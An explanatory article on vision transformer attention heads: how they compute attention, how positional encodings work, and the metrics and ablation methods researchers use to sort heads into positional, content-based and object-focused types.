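# Types of attention head in vision transformers and what they appear to compute

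## What an attention head does in an image transformer

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and uses attention heads to pass information between the vectors until it can produce a label or a general description of the image. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google introduced the design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They changed as little as possible from the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues had built for machine translation.

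Some of the 144 heads in a common mid-sized ViT read from a neighbouring patch regardless of what the image shows. Others read from patches with similar content, or from the main object in the image. Researchers have named types of head after these patterns. Whether such a name captures what a head computes depends on how a single head works.

### One image through ViT-B/16

Much of the research on head types uses ViT-B/16, where "B" stands for the Base size and 16 is the patch width in pixels. The model cuts a 224 by 224 pixel colour image into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each containing 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector called a patch token, which also has length 768 in this model. The model places a class token (CLS), a learned vector that belongs to no patch, before the patch tokens. (Some newer models also add a few register tokens, where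 the network can store global information.) The model then adds position information and sends all 197 tokens through 12 blocks.

Each block has two steps. In the attention layer, 12 heads work in parallel and move information between tokens. A small two-layer network, the MLP, then processes every token separately. Neither step replaces the token. Each adds its result to what was there before:

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

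Here $z_\ell$ holds all the tokens after block $\ell$, and MSA (multi-head self-attention) is the attention layer. LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector before it enters a layer.

After the last block, the original ViT's classifier reads only the class token. This token starts out identical for every image, and only attention layers move information between tokens, so all the information the classifier gets about the image comes through attention heads. A head in the last block can affect the label only through what it adds to the class token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that averaging the patch tokens instead works about as well with a suitable learning rate.

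### Where a head reads and what it writes

A head in ViT-B/16 has four learned matrices. Three of them, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, shrink a token's 768 numbers to 64, and $W_O$ expands 64 numbers back to 768. Write $x_i$ for the normalised vector of token $i$. The head then computes, leaving out constant bias terms,

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{64}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

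The head computes a query, $W_Q x_i$, for each token $i$ and a key, $W_K x_j$, for each token $j$. The query-key score $s_{ij}$ is their dot product, scaled down. The dot product is scaled because, for two random 64-dimensional vectors with unit variance in each component, it has a variance of 64, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores of that size would leave the softmax with almost no gradient. The softmax turns the scores of token $i$ into positive weights that sum to one. The weights for all tokens form the attention map, a 197 by 197 table. The head then uses the weights of token $i$ to average the value vectors $W_V x_j$, and $W_O$ turns the average into the head output $h_i$.

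Because the attention weights must sum to one, a head still assigns weight to some tokens even if nothing in the image matches its query.

The formula describes two separate operations. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) separates them by multiplying the matrices together in pairs. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ determines the attention map, which is where the head reads. The product $W_O W_V$ determines what the head takes from a token and what it writes at the destination. Neither product constrains the other. The paper studies small language models without MLPs and sets layer normalisation aside, so its other findings may not hold for images, but this regrouping is algebra and applies to a ViT head too.

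A head type defined by attention maps alone describes where a head reads from but not what it writes. Three heads could have the same attention map, concentrated on a dog's face, and each write something different. One could write evidence for the label "dog", another something about fur colour, and the third the negative of what an earlier head wrote, which would erase it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such erasing heads in language models.

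Most papers describe an attention layer as joining its heads' results end to end and multiplying the combined vector by one output matrix. Splitting that matrix into one piece per head and summing the heads' separate outputs gives exactly the same result. Researchers can therefore attribute an output vector to an individual head, or delete that vector (ablation) and see what changes. The sum is exact only within the layer. Later layers apply normalisation, softmax and MLPs to the total, so deleting a head in block 3 also changes the input of every head from block 4 onwards.

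### The residual stream

Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, to which every attention layer and MLP adds its output. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and layers influence each other only through it. A head can write into directions that some later head reads and the others barely use. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

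In ViT-B/16, 144 heads with 64 dimensions each and 12 MLPs with 3,072 hidden units each write into the same 768-dimensional residual stream. Their outputs must overlap, which makes a token in the middle of the network hard to interpret directly.

A bright square in an attention map means that the head attends strongly to the token at that grid position. Papers usually draw the map on top of the photograph, which makes the head seem to be looking at the pixels under the square. But by block 9, eight earlier blocks have added information from other parts of the image to that token, and it may hold little about its own patch.

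### Why position has to be added

Suppose the model received the patch tokens with no information about where they came from, and someone shuffled the patches like the pieces of a jigsaw. Each query, key and value depends only on its own token, so they would move with the patches. The score between any two patches would stay the same, and a weighted sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Normalisation and MLPs treat each token separately. Every patch token would thus come out of the block unchanged, only in a new place, and the class token would come out exactly as before. The same holds for all 12 blocks. A photograph and its scrambled version would get the same label with the same confidence. (Papers often say that attention is "invariant" to order. That is strictly true of the class token. The patch outputs are reordered along with the inputs, a property known as equivariance.)

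Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 without position information, so its input was an unordered set of patches. They tested it on ImageNet, the standard photo-classification benchmark, with a linear classifier fitted to five labelled examples per class. It reached 61.4% accuracy, against 64.2% for the same model with positions, so a lot of classification works from the contents of patches alone. But a model trained with positions relies on them. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) took the internal features that carry position and moved them between patches, leaving the image unchanged. The ImageNet accuracy of three such models fell by 24 to 31 points.

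Two ways of supplying position recur in this literature. With absolute positional embedding (APE), the choice of the original ViT, the model learns one vector for each grid position and adds it to the patch token once, before the first block. These vectors contain nothing about rows and columns at the start of training, and the model has to learn the layout of the grid from data. It does: Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that nearby positions, and positions in the same row or column, end up with similar vectors. Rotary positional embedding (RoPE) adds nothing to the tokens. Instead, every attention layer splits the 64 numbers of each query and key into 32 pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. It rotates 16 of them by angles proportional to the patch's row and the other 16 by angles proportional to its column. For a pair $q$ from a patch in row $a$ and the matching pair $k$ from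 a patch in row $b$,

$$(R_{\theta a}\, q)\cdot(R_{\theta b}\, k) = q \cdot R_{\theta(b-a)}\, k$$

where $R$ is a rotation and $\theta$ a fixed rate. The score depends on how many rows apart the patches are and not on which rows they occupy.

This difference changes how a head can use position. Under APE, position is part of the token, so a head can use it to choose where to attend and can also copy it to other tokens. If a token entering the first block is content plus position, $c_i + p_i$, then (normalisation aside) its query-key score with another token is the sum of four terms: content with content, position with position, and two mixed terms. A head attends by location when the position term dominates, and by what the patches show when the content term dominates. RoPE applies position afresh in every block but leaves the values unrotated, so position enters only through where heads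 attend. Mannes and colleagues note that recent models have moved from APE to RoPE for better accuracy and better performance on image sizes beyond those seen in training.

### The training methods

The same architecture can learn from quite different signals. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) compared heads across six training methods, which it sorted into three families.

In supervised training, the network learns to predict the class that people have assigned to each image. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder on captioned images so that each image and its own caption get similar vectors. Walmer and colleagues count both methods as explicit supervision because the training signal comes from outside the image.

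DINO trains a network without labels to give matching outputs for differently cropped and altered views of the same image. Walmer and colleagues group it with the contrastive methods, although, unlike a typical contrastive method, it does not use other images as distractors. Its successors, DINOv2 and DINOv3, are also self-supervised, and the DINOv3 models use RoPE.

Masked reconstruction hides part of the image and trains the network to predict what is missing. MAE uses a separate decoder for the prediction and discards it after training. BEiT has no separate decoder, so the later blocks of the ViT have to make the prediction, which strongly affects how they behave.

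### Where the idea of head types came from

The idea that there are different types of attention head is older than the ViT. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues wrote that the heads of their translation model "clearly learn to perform different tasks", and showed a few examples. In 2019, two groups working on language quantified these differences.

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through BERT, a language model whose base version has 12 layers of 12 heads. Four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one. Some heads in the lower layers spread their attention thinly over the whole passage. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to the separator token that marks the end of a text segment. Changing that attention hardly affected BERT's output, so Clark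 and colleagues suspected that a head attends to the separator when its function does not apply.

They also tested whether heads track grammatical relations, taking the other word with the highest attention weight as the head's prediction for each word. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for the best fixed-offset rule, which always picks the word two places to the left. No head did well across all grammatical relations. The best scored 34.5%, against 26.3% for a fixed-offset rule.

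In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) similarly classified heads in translation models, using explicit criteria. They counted a head as positional if it attended most strongly to the same relative position at least 90% of the time, and as syntactic if it beat a positional guess at some grammatical relation by at least 10%. One head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. They then trained the model to switch heads off. An English–Russian model could lose 38 of its 48 encoder heads with a drop of only 0.15 BLEU (a standard 100-point score of translation quality), and the positional and syntactic heads were switched off last. This is the best early evidence that the types are meaningful. However, the rest of the encoder kept training while heads were removed, so the remaining heads could have taken over work from the others. The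 result therefore shows how few heads a translation model needs more clearly than it shows what each head did in the original model.

Even the simplest type of head, which reads from a fixed position, can carry information about content, because where a head reads is separate from what it writes. Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019), in *ExBERT*, looked at a BERT head that always reads from the next word and searched a text for places where the head produced similar output. In all of the top 50 matches, the head again read from the next word, but the matches also tended to share grammatical features. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites evidence that some heads are specialised and others redundant, and that what a head contributes depends on context and on the other heads.

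These methods carried over easily to images because the ViT treats patches exactly as a language model treats words. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also copied the Base and Large sizes from BERT, so ViT-B has the same 12 layers of 12 heads that Clark and colleagues had catalogued, and the same tools for drawing and comparing attention maps work on it. The first ViT paper also gave a reason to study individual heads by showing that, in the lowest layers, some attended to most of the image while others attended to patches close to the query patch.

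The analogy with language models is looser than the shared architecture suggests. Linguists had annotated sentences with grammatical relations, so a claim like "this head finds direct objects" could be checked against their labels. Images can be labelled with outlines of objects and their parts, but they have nothing as rich as a grammar to describe how patches relate. Neighbouring patches also tend to look alike, far more than neighbouring words tend to share a meaning. When a ViT head attends mostly to patches near the query patch, the attention map alone therefore doesn't show whether the head is responding to their position or their similarity.

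## What makes two heads the same type

Researchers sort heads into types by where a head attends, why it attends there, what it writes into the residual stream, and what fails without it. They often don't separate these four criteria, and the usual labels mix them. "Local" describes where a head attends, and "positional" describes why it attends there. Calling a head a "dog detector" is a claim about what it writes, and calling it "important" usually means that the model got worse when someone removed it.

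Voita and colleagues identified positional heads in translation models by where they attend, but the label "positional" implies that they attend there because of position. That inference is fairly safe in text, because the word one place to the left can be almost anything, so a head that consistently attends to it is unlikely to be responding to content. The inference is much riskier in photographs, where neighbouring patches look alike and a head may attend to them because of that similarity.

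### Where a head attends

The most common measure is attention distance. For each patch, take the distance to every patch on the grid, weight it by attention, and average the results:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\sum_j A_{ij}\,d_{ij}}{\sum_j A_{ij}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of patches and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between patches $i$ and $j$, in patch widths. Both sums over $j$ exclude the class token because it has no position on the grid. Walmer and colleagues rescale the grid to a 1 by 1 square, so their values are fractions of the image's width.

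On a 14 by 14 grid, a head that reads only from the query patch itself has an attention distance of 0, and a head that spreads its attention evenly over the image has one of about 7. But a head that always reads from the single patch seven columns away also has an attention distance of 7. Entropy separates these two cases:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_j A_{ij}\ln A_{ij}$$

A head's attention entropy is 0 when each patch attends to only one token and reaches its maximum, ln 197 ≈ 5.28, when attention is uniform over all 197 tokens.

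Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, objected that a single average distance hides too much spatial detail. They replaced it with a profile of the average attention from a patch to itself, to each patch in the ring immediately around it, to each patch in the next ring, and so on. They then computed the entropy of this profile, which differs from $H$. Suppose a patch spreads its attention evenly over its eight immediate neighbours. Its entropy is ln 8 ≈ 2.08 by the formula above, but 0 by Li and colleagues' measure, because all the attention falls in one ring. A head described as "low-entropy" in one paper may therefore not be low-entropy by the measure used in another.

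For heads that seem to follow objects, researchers compare the attention map with an outline of the object. Let $M$ be the smallest set of patches that holds a chosen share of the attention, and $G$ the set of patches that the object covers. The overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), is

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M\cap G|}{|M\cup G|}$$

which runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (an exact match). Walmer and colleagues kept 60% of the class token's attention and compared the result with outlines from PartImageNet, a collection of photographs with labelled object parts. They also repeated the comparison with the average map of the patch tokens. In both cases they reported the best head in each layer. That is a reasonable way to find out whether a layer separates objects from background at all, but it says little about the layer's other heads.

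### Why a head attends there

If position alone decides where a head attends, its map should stay the same from one image to the next. The most direct check is the variance of each entry of the map across images $x$, averaged over all pairs of patches:

$$V = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{Var}_x\big[A_{ij}(x)\big]$$

Li and colleagues tested the same idea in two other ways. They plotted how much each head's ring entropy varied over 1,000 ImageNet images, and they arranged the maps of all 144 heads on all 1,000 images in a plane, with similar maps close together. Some heads from lower layers formed their own tight clusters, and Li and colleagues called these heads content-agnostic. Heads from higher layers were scattered, and they called these content-relevant. The second method is safer because a head could put all its attention on one patch in every image, but a different patch each time.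 Its ordinary entropy $H$ would then always be 0, even though its map changed from image to image.

Even a stable attention map does not show whether a head attends by position or by content. Nearby patches look alike in most photographs, so a head that attends to similar content will also attend nearby. A toy example with four patches shows the problem precisely.

The patches lie in a row, at positions 0 to 3, and show A, A, B, B. One head splits its attention equally between a patch and its fixed partner: 0 goes with 1, and 2 with 3. A second head splits its attention equally among all patches with the same content. Both produce this map:

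$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 & 0\\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0.5 & 0.5\\ 0 & 0 & 0.5 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Each patch gives half its attention to itself, at distance 0, and half to a neighbour, at distance 1. The attention distance is therefore 0.5 for both heads. No measure computed from this map can tell them apart. Now reorder the contents to A, B, A, B:

| Head | Order of contents | Patch 0 attends to | Attention distance | Entropy |
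|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed partner | A, A, B, B | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Same content | A, A, B, B | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Fixed partner | A, B, A, B | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Same content | A, B, A, B | 0 and 2 | 1.0 | 0.69 |

The first head still pairs neighbours. For the second head, the matching patch is now two steps away, so its attention distance rises to 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. Entropy stays at ln 2 ≈ 0.69 in all four cases because each patch divides its attention equally between two patches.

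The same test works on a full grid. Shuffle the patches so that position $i$ now holds the content that used to be at position $\pi(i)$, and leave the positional signal of every slot in place. Call the new map $A'$. The two explanations then make different predictions:

$$\text{position only: } A'_{ij} = A_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{content only: } A'_{ij} = A_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$$

When the patches move, a content-based attention map moves with them, while a positional map stays in place. Many heads will fall between the two, and splitting the query-key score into position and content terms gives a finer measure of the mixture.

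Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, applied this patch shuffle to small ViTs trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Mannes measured the tokens rather than the maps of individual heads, computing the token similarity for every pair of patches and then the rank correlation between that similarity and the patches' closeness on the grid. A high correlation means that nearby patches have similar tokens.

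Untrained models without any positional signal already reached a correlation of about 0.57 to 0.64, which came from the architecture and the images. Trained models without positional signals also showed spatial structure, but it fell to nearly zero in every layer when Mannes shuffled the patches. In models trained with APE, RoPE or fixed sinusoidal position vectors, a substantial part of the structure survived the shuffling. This required the positional signal to be reliable during training. When Mannes trained models with positional embeddings but shuffled the patches afresh at every training step, their spatial structure collapsed just as it did in the models without positions.

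Mannes and colleagues repeated the measurement on widely used pretrained models and added a control in which they shuffled the patches and also removed the positional signal. In four RoPE models, the correlation at block 4 (counting from 0) was between 0.37 and 0.95 after shuffling alone. Removing the rotations as well reduced it to between 0.011 and 0.018, so almost all the structure that survived the shuffle came from position.

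Mannes treats the result as an indicator of how far a model relies on position, not as a clean separation of position from content. The test is limited partly because a shuffled photograph is a very unusual input. When Mannes and colleagues gave each patch of an image the positional vector of another patch, which for an APE model amounts to the same shuffle, the accuracy of a supervised ViT-B fell from 81.2% to 28.5%. If a head in a late layer attends to dogs' faces, for example, the shuffled image contains only fragments of a face, and the head's map might match neither prediction. A map that stays in place is therefore good evidence for position, while one that matches neither prediction shows that content matters somewhere, possibly only in an earlier layer that supplies this head's input.

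### Centred photographs

Averaging a head's attention map over many images should remove what is particular to each image and leave the pattern the head produces whatever the image. This fails when the images have a layout in common. People usually put the object they are photographing in the middle, so a head that attends to objects can have the same average map as one that always attends to the center.

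Walmer and colleagues averaged the class token's attention over 5,000 ImageNet images, 100 from each of 50 classes. In the later layers of DINO and MoCo, another contrastive model, many of the average maps were round blobs in the centre. Walmer and colleagues attributed this to the way people take photographs, since these heads tend to focus on the main foreground object and that object tends to be in the centre. A head that always attends to the centre, whatever the image shows, would produce the same average.

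Overlap with object outlines is weaker evidence here than it seems, because a head can overlap with an object without responding to it. Suppose an object covers the central 8 by 8 patches of a 14 by 14 grid, and a head always attends to the central 6 by 6. All 36 attended patches lie on the object, so the IoU is 36/64 ≈ 0.56. If the object moves three columns to the left, only 24 of the attended patches lie on it and the IoU drops to 24/76 ≈ 0.32, whereas a head that followed the object would stay at 0.56.

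So the useful evidence comes from images where the object is off-centre, either originally or after cropping. A fixed central mask is also a good baseline, because an object-focused head should outperform it. The maps for individual images are more informative than their average. The variance $V$ also helps, because it is close to zero for a head with a fixed preference and larger for one whose attention shifts with the object's position.

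### What a head writes

Distance, entropy, variance and overlap all describe the attention map, but they can reveal little about what a head computes. Mannes and colleagues switched off the rotations in the first six blocks of four RoPE models and looked for heads that restored the lost positional structure in later blocks. In each model, they compared the two heads that restored the most with the two heads on which positional structure in the early blocks normally depended most. The restoring heads attended to nearer patches and with lower entropy in all four models, but in one model the difference in distance was only 4% of the largest difference between any two heads. Mannes and colleagues concluded that these statistics do not explain what the restoring heads compute.

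Token $j$ adds $A_{ij}\,W_O W_V x_j$ to the head output. The size of this term is $A_{ij}\,\lVert W_O W_V x_j\rVert$, so a token with a high attention weight adds little if its transformed value is small. According to *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), such terms can be read as contributions from parts of the image only if the tokens still contain purely local information, as they do in the first block.

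Suppose both heads in the four-patch example have the same $W_V$ and $W_O$, and the values reflect only what a patch shows. With the order A, A, B, B, the heads attend to the same patches and average two copies of the same content, so they write the same output. With A, B, A, B, the fixed-partner head writes a blend of A and B at every patch, while the other head still writes pure A at the A patches and pure B at the B patches. Two heads can therefore attend to the same places and write the same output on one set of images, but differ in both on another.

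A head output has 768 numbers, which makes it hard to name. One way to give it a meaning is to ask how much it adds to the score of a particular class. In a ViT that classifies from the class token, the score for class $c$ is, apart from a constant, the dot product of the final class token with a learned vector. Hold the scaling of the last normalisation at its original value, and fold it into that vector to get $u_c$. The head's direct effect on the class score is then

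$$\text{direct effect} = u_c\cdot h_{\mathrm{CLS}}$$

where $h_{\mathrm{CLS}}$ is what the head adds to the class token. If this is reliably positive for "dog" on images of dogs, the head writes evidence for dogs, wherever it attends.

A head with no direct effect on the class score can still affect it indirectly. The classifier never reads the patch tokens, so a head that only moves information between patches cannot affect the score directly, but a later head can copy that information to the class token.

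### What fails without a head

To ablate a head, researchers have to replace its output with something, and there are three common choices:

$$\text{zero: } h_i(x)\to 0 \qquad \text{mean: } h_i(x)\to \bar h_i \qquad \text{resampling: } h_i(x)\to h_i(x')$$

Here $\bar h_i$ is the head's average output over a dataset and $x'$ is another image. Zero ablation is the simplest method, and Li and colleagues did this by setting a head's whole attention map to zero. But a zero output may never occur in normal operation, in which case the later layers receive an input unlike any in training. Kadem and Zheng (2026) note in their review of such methods, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, that replacing the output with its average reduces this risk. Resampling reduces it further because the head produced the replacement output from a real image, although that output may not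 fit the rest of the current image.

The three methods also remove different information. If a head writes the same vector on every image, mean ablation and resampling change nothing, while zero ablation may seriously impair the model.

This probably applies to one of the heads that looked most important to Li and colleagues, who tested four pretrained ViTs and studied one in detail. Removing head 9 in the first layer of that model had a large effect on its predictions, and they traced the head's importance to the class token attending to itself. But the class token is still identical for every image at that point, so a head that reads almost only from it must write almost the same vector to it each time. Zero ablation deletes this constant, which the rest of the network was trained to rely on. Mean ablation would probably have shown that the head adds very little information about the image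 to the class token.

Mannes and colleagues compared all three kinds of replacement, but on features of the residual stream rather than on heads. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each token as a combination of a few recurring directions, to find 20 features that encode row and column in a supervised ViT-B. The intact model classified 81.2% of images correctly. Setting the features to zero reduced accuracy to 61.5%, replacing them with their average reduced it to 62.8%, and replacing them with values from the same grid position in another image reduced it only to 80.8%.

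The replacement behind the last result preserved exactly what the features encode, because the same grid position in another image has the same row and column. That result alone would make the features seem irrelevant. When Mannes and colleagues instead took the values from a different patch of the same image, accuracy fell to 56.0%. Averaging the features separately for each grid position would also have preserved the position. For the same reason, resampling between images can make a head that supplies positional information look unimportant.

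Ablation also needs a control, because deleting almost any active part of a network does some harm. When Mannes and colleagues set other, equally active features to zero, accuracy fell to 76.6%. Most, but not all, of the damage from deleting the positional features was therefore specific to position.

The total effect of a head is the change in the model's output when the head's output is replaced and every later layer recomputes. The direct effect is the change when the later layers' outputs are held fixed. The difference comes through other heads and MLPs. Either effect can be much larger than the other, because later layers may depend on what the head wrote or compensate for its absence.

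Li and colleagues measured the total effect by the drop in the probability of the correct class and by the overall change in the predicted probabilities. They also measured how far the output of the head's own layer moved, separately for the class token and the patch tokens. This second measure captures how much the head changes the residual stream before later layers act on it, but it is not a direct effect because it does not involve the class scores.

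The two kinds of measure sometimes disagreed. One head in the second layer always made each patch attend to the patch above it. Removing it changed its layer's output considerably on nearly every image but barely changed the final predictions. Li and colleagues found a head in the third layer with a similar pattern and suggested that it hid the importance of the second-layer head. Kadem and Zheng explain that when two components do the same job, removing either one has little effect, so their role becomes clear only when both are removed. A small total effect can therefore mean that a head does nothing useful or that another component can do its job.

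Li and colleagues could also remove part of a head by zeroing only the attention between patches, or only the attention to or from the class token. Head 4 in the first layer, for example, mattered only through attention between patches. Its direct effect on the class score was therefore negligible but its total effect was large, so it would fall at opposite ends of a ranking depending on which measure was used.

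### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, language researchers argued about whether attention weights explain what a model does. Their experiments used text models much simpler than a ViT, mostly with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word. But their arguments also apply to head types defined by attention maps.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested two things they expected to be true if attention explains a prediction. Words with high attention weights should be the ones that other methods identify as important, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

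Jain and Wallace compared attention with the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each word, and with the change in output when they deleted a word. On film reviews, attention had an average rank correlation of about 0.37 with the gradient and about 0.30 with deletion, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also shuffled the attention weights or searched for very different ones, and the prediction often stayed almost the same. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to the word "waste", but weights that emphasised "was" instead gave the same prediction. In some cases, such as recognising diabetes from hospital notes, a few words were decisive and changing the attention did change the output.

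Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the model's decision changed. Removing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random item, but in their main model, neither removal changed the decision for 84 to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset. They then removed items one after another until the decision changed. In 10 of 16 models, removing items in order of gradient took fewer removals than removing them in order of attention weight for more than half of the texts. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

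Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the weak correlations but disputed the second test. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained model would produce them. A second set of weights that gives the same answer also shows only that the first is not the only possible explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some of the datasets could not settle the question, because the models barely needed attention and changing it would be expected to have little effect. On one set of news articles, replacing the learned weights with uniform ones lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, only from 0.964 to 0.960.

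They then tested whether the weights contain useful information by giving them to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.404 with uniform weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with weights from the original model. It scored 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend differently while making similar predictions, so the original weights were not arbitrary. The result was less clear on a similar anaemia task, where the alternative weights did as well as the original ones (0.932 against 0.931).

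Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) identified a further complication in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*: later parts of a model can use the pattern of weights itself as a signal, in addition to the content that the weights select. In a ViT, this could happen when a head reads from a token whose value vector is always the same. Only the amount of attention then varies in that part of the head's output, so the weight carries the signal and the highlighted token may be of no interest in itself.

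Kadem and Zheng say the dispute resulted in a distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people, and faithful if it correctly describes what the model uses. A bright patch of attention on a dog's face is highly plausible, but finding out whether it is faithful requires an intervention.

For types of head, the criticism in Jain and Wallace's "Attention is not Explanation" is narrower than the title suggests. Jain and Wallace asked why a model made one particular prediction, whereas a head type is a regularity over thousands of images. The attention map is enough to establish that a head attends to the patch above. The objections apply to inferring from this what the model uses the head for.

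Jain and Wallace also found that in simpler models that did not mix words before the attention layer, the correlation between attention and the gradient rose to about 0.65 on the film reviews. They suspected that mixing lowers the correlation because the weights then refer to blends of words, while attention maps show them over single words. ViT tokens also become more blended with every block. If the analogy holds, maps from late layers, including the central blobs that Walmer and colleagues interpreted as attention to objects, need the most support from other evidence.

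## Heads that attend by position

The simplest positional head always reads from the same place relative to the query patch, such as one column to the left. A convolution, the basic operation of most image networks before the ViT, consists entirely of such reads. A 3 by 3 convolution computes a new vector for each patch from that patch and its eight neighbours, applying a different learned matrix to each of the nine. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019), in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, proved that an attention layer with enough heads can reproduce any convolution. They then trained small models to test whether attention layers learn to do this in practice.

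### A 3 by 3 kernel from nine heads

At grid position $q$, a 3 by 3 convolution computes

$$y_q = b + \sum_{\delta} W_\delta\, x_{q+\delta}$$

where $\delta$ runs over the nine offsets from $(-1,-1)$ to $(1,1)$ and each offset has its own matrix $W_\delta$. An attention layer computes

$$y_q = b + \sum_h W_O^h W_V^h \sum_j A^h_{qj}\, x_j$$

Now give the layer nine heads, and suppose that head $h$ puts all its attention on the patch at offset $\delta_h$, with a different offset for each head. The inner sum then has only one term left, $x_{q+\delta_h}$, and the layer computes $b + \sum_h W_O^h W_V^h\, x_{q+\delta_h}$. If $W_O^h W_V^h$ equals $W_{\delta_h}$ for every head, this is the convolution. (Patches at the edge of the image lack some neighbours, so the image needs a border of zeros for the match to be exact.)

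The heads also have to be wide enough. A layer of ViT-B has 12 heads, more than the nine it needs, but each head passes on only 64 numbers, so the theorem guarantees an exact match only for convolutions with up to 64 output channels, not 768. Cordonnier and colleagues recommend giving every head the full output width.

The remaining step is to make a head attend to one offset whatever the image shows. The proof uses a relative positional encoding, which adds a term to the query-key score that depends only on the offset $\delta$ between the two patches. It sets the content part of the score to zero and chooses

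$$s(\delta) = -\alpha\,\lVert \delta - \Delta_h\rVert^2$$

where $\Delta_h$ is the offset that head $h$ prefers and $\alpha$ controls how sharply it prefers it. Multiplying out the square gives $-\alpha(\lVert\delta\rVert^2 - 2\Delta_h\cdot\delta + \lVert\Delta_h\rVert^2)$. The last term is the same for every patch, so it cancels in the softmax. The rest is the dot product of three numbers that describe the offset, $(\lVert\delta\rVert^2, \delta_1, \delta_2)$, with three numbers that belong to the head. Three dimensions are therefore enough to encode position for this purpose.

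Far from the image's edges, a head with $\alpha = 1$ gives its preferred patch about 32% of its attention, and one with $\alpha = 5$ gives it about 97%. The weight reaches exactly 100% only as $\alpha$ grows without limit, but in practice a computer rounds it to 100% at a moderate $\alpha$.

The result also holds for heads that attend to several patches, as long as weighted sums of their attention patterns, with negative weights allowed, can produce each single-offset pattern. Suppose one head splits its attention equally between a patch and its left neighbour, and another attends only to the patch itself. Twice the first pattern minus the second gives a pattern that attends only to the left neighbour. A layer can therefore compute a convolution even if none of its individual attention maps looks like a convolution.

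The theorem covers relative encodings, but the two schemes common in ViTs can also produce offset attention. Under APE, this attention must come from the position-with-position term of the score, so the query and key matrices must match each patch's position vector with that of, for example, the patch to its left. Under RoPE, suppose that the query and key each contain a component that is the same for every patch. For one pair of dimensions, let $\varphi$ be the angle from the query component to the key component. The score between patches $n$ rows apart is then proportional to $\cos(\varphi + \theta n)$, which is largest where $\theta n = -\varphi$. The angle therefore determines which offset scores highest, and adding pairs with different rates $\theta$ narrows the peak.

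### What small attention models learned

An attention layer can act as a convolution, but training won't necessarily make it do so. Cordonnier and colleagues trained models with six attention layers of nine heads each on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Each token covered 2 by 2 pixels, far less than a ViT patch, and the classifier's input was the average of all tokens.

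In one version, the heads used the formula above and could attend only by position, each to a single round region. Each head learned where to centre its attention and how widely to spread it. The centres started at random, but by the end of training those of the nine heads in layer 4 formed a grid around the query pixel. Heads in layers 1 and 2 attended close to the query, while some heads in later layers attended further away. Within each layer, the heads' regions hardly overlapped. The model classified 93.8% of test images correctly, the same as ResNet18, a small convolutional network. The experiment can't show whether heads that could also respond to content would attend by position.

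A second version learned its own encoding of offsets, and its attention still did not depend on content. Some heads in the first two layers, and a few in the third, learned to attend to single pixels, though the formula did not require it. Others learned left-right symmetric patterns or attended to distant positions. This version's accuracy was 91.8%.

The third version could use both position and content, which makes it the closest to a real ViT. After averaging its attention maps over 100 test images, Cordonnier and colleagues found heads in layers 2 and 3 that attended at a fixed offset, and the pattern moved with the query pixel. Other heads relied more on content. The fixed-offset heads are the paper's best evidence that heads learn to attend by position even when they can use content, but they come from its least accurate model. Cordonnier and colleagues attribute the model's lower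 accuracy, 87.1%, to the difficulty of training its larger number of parameters.

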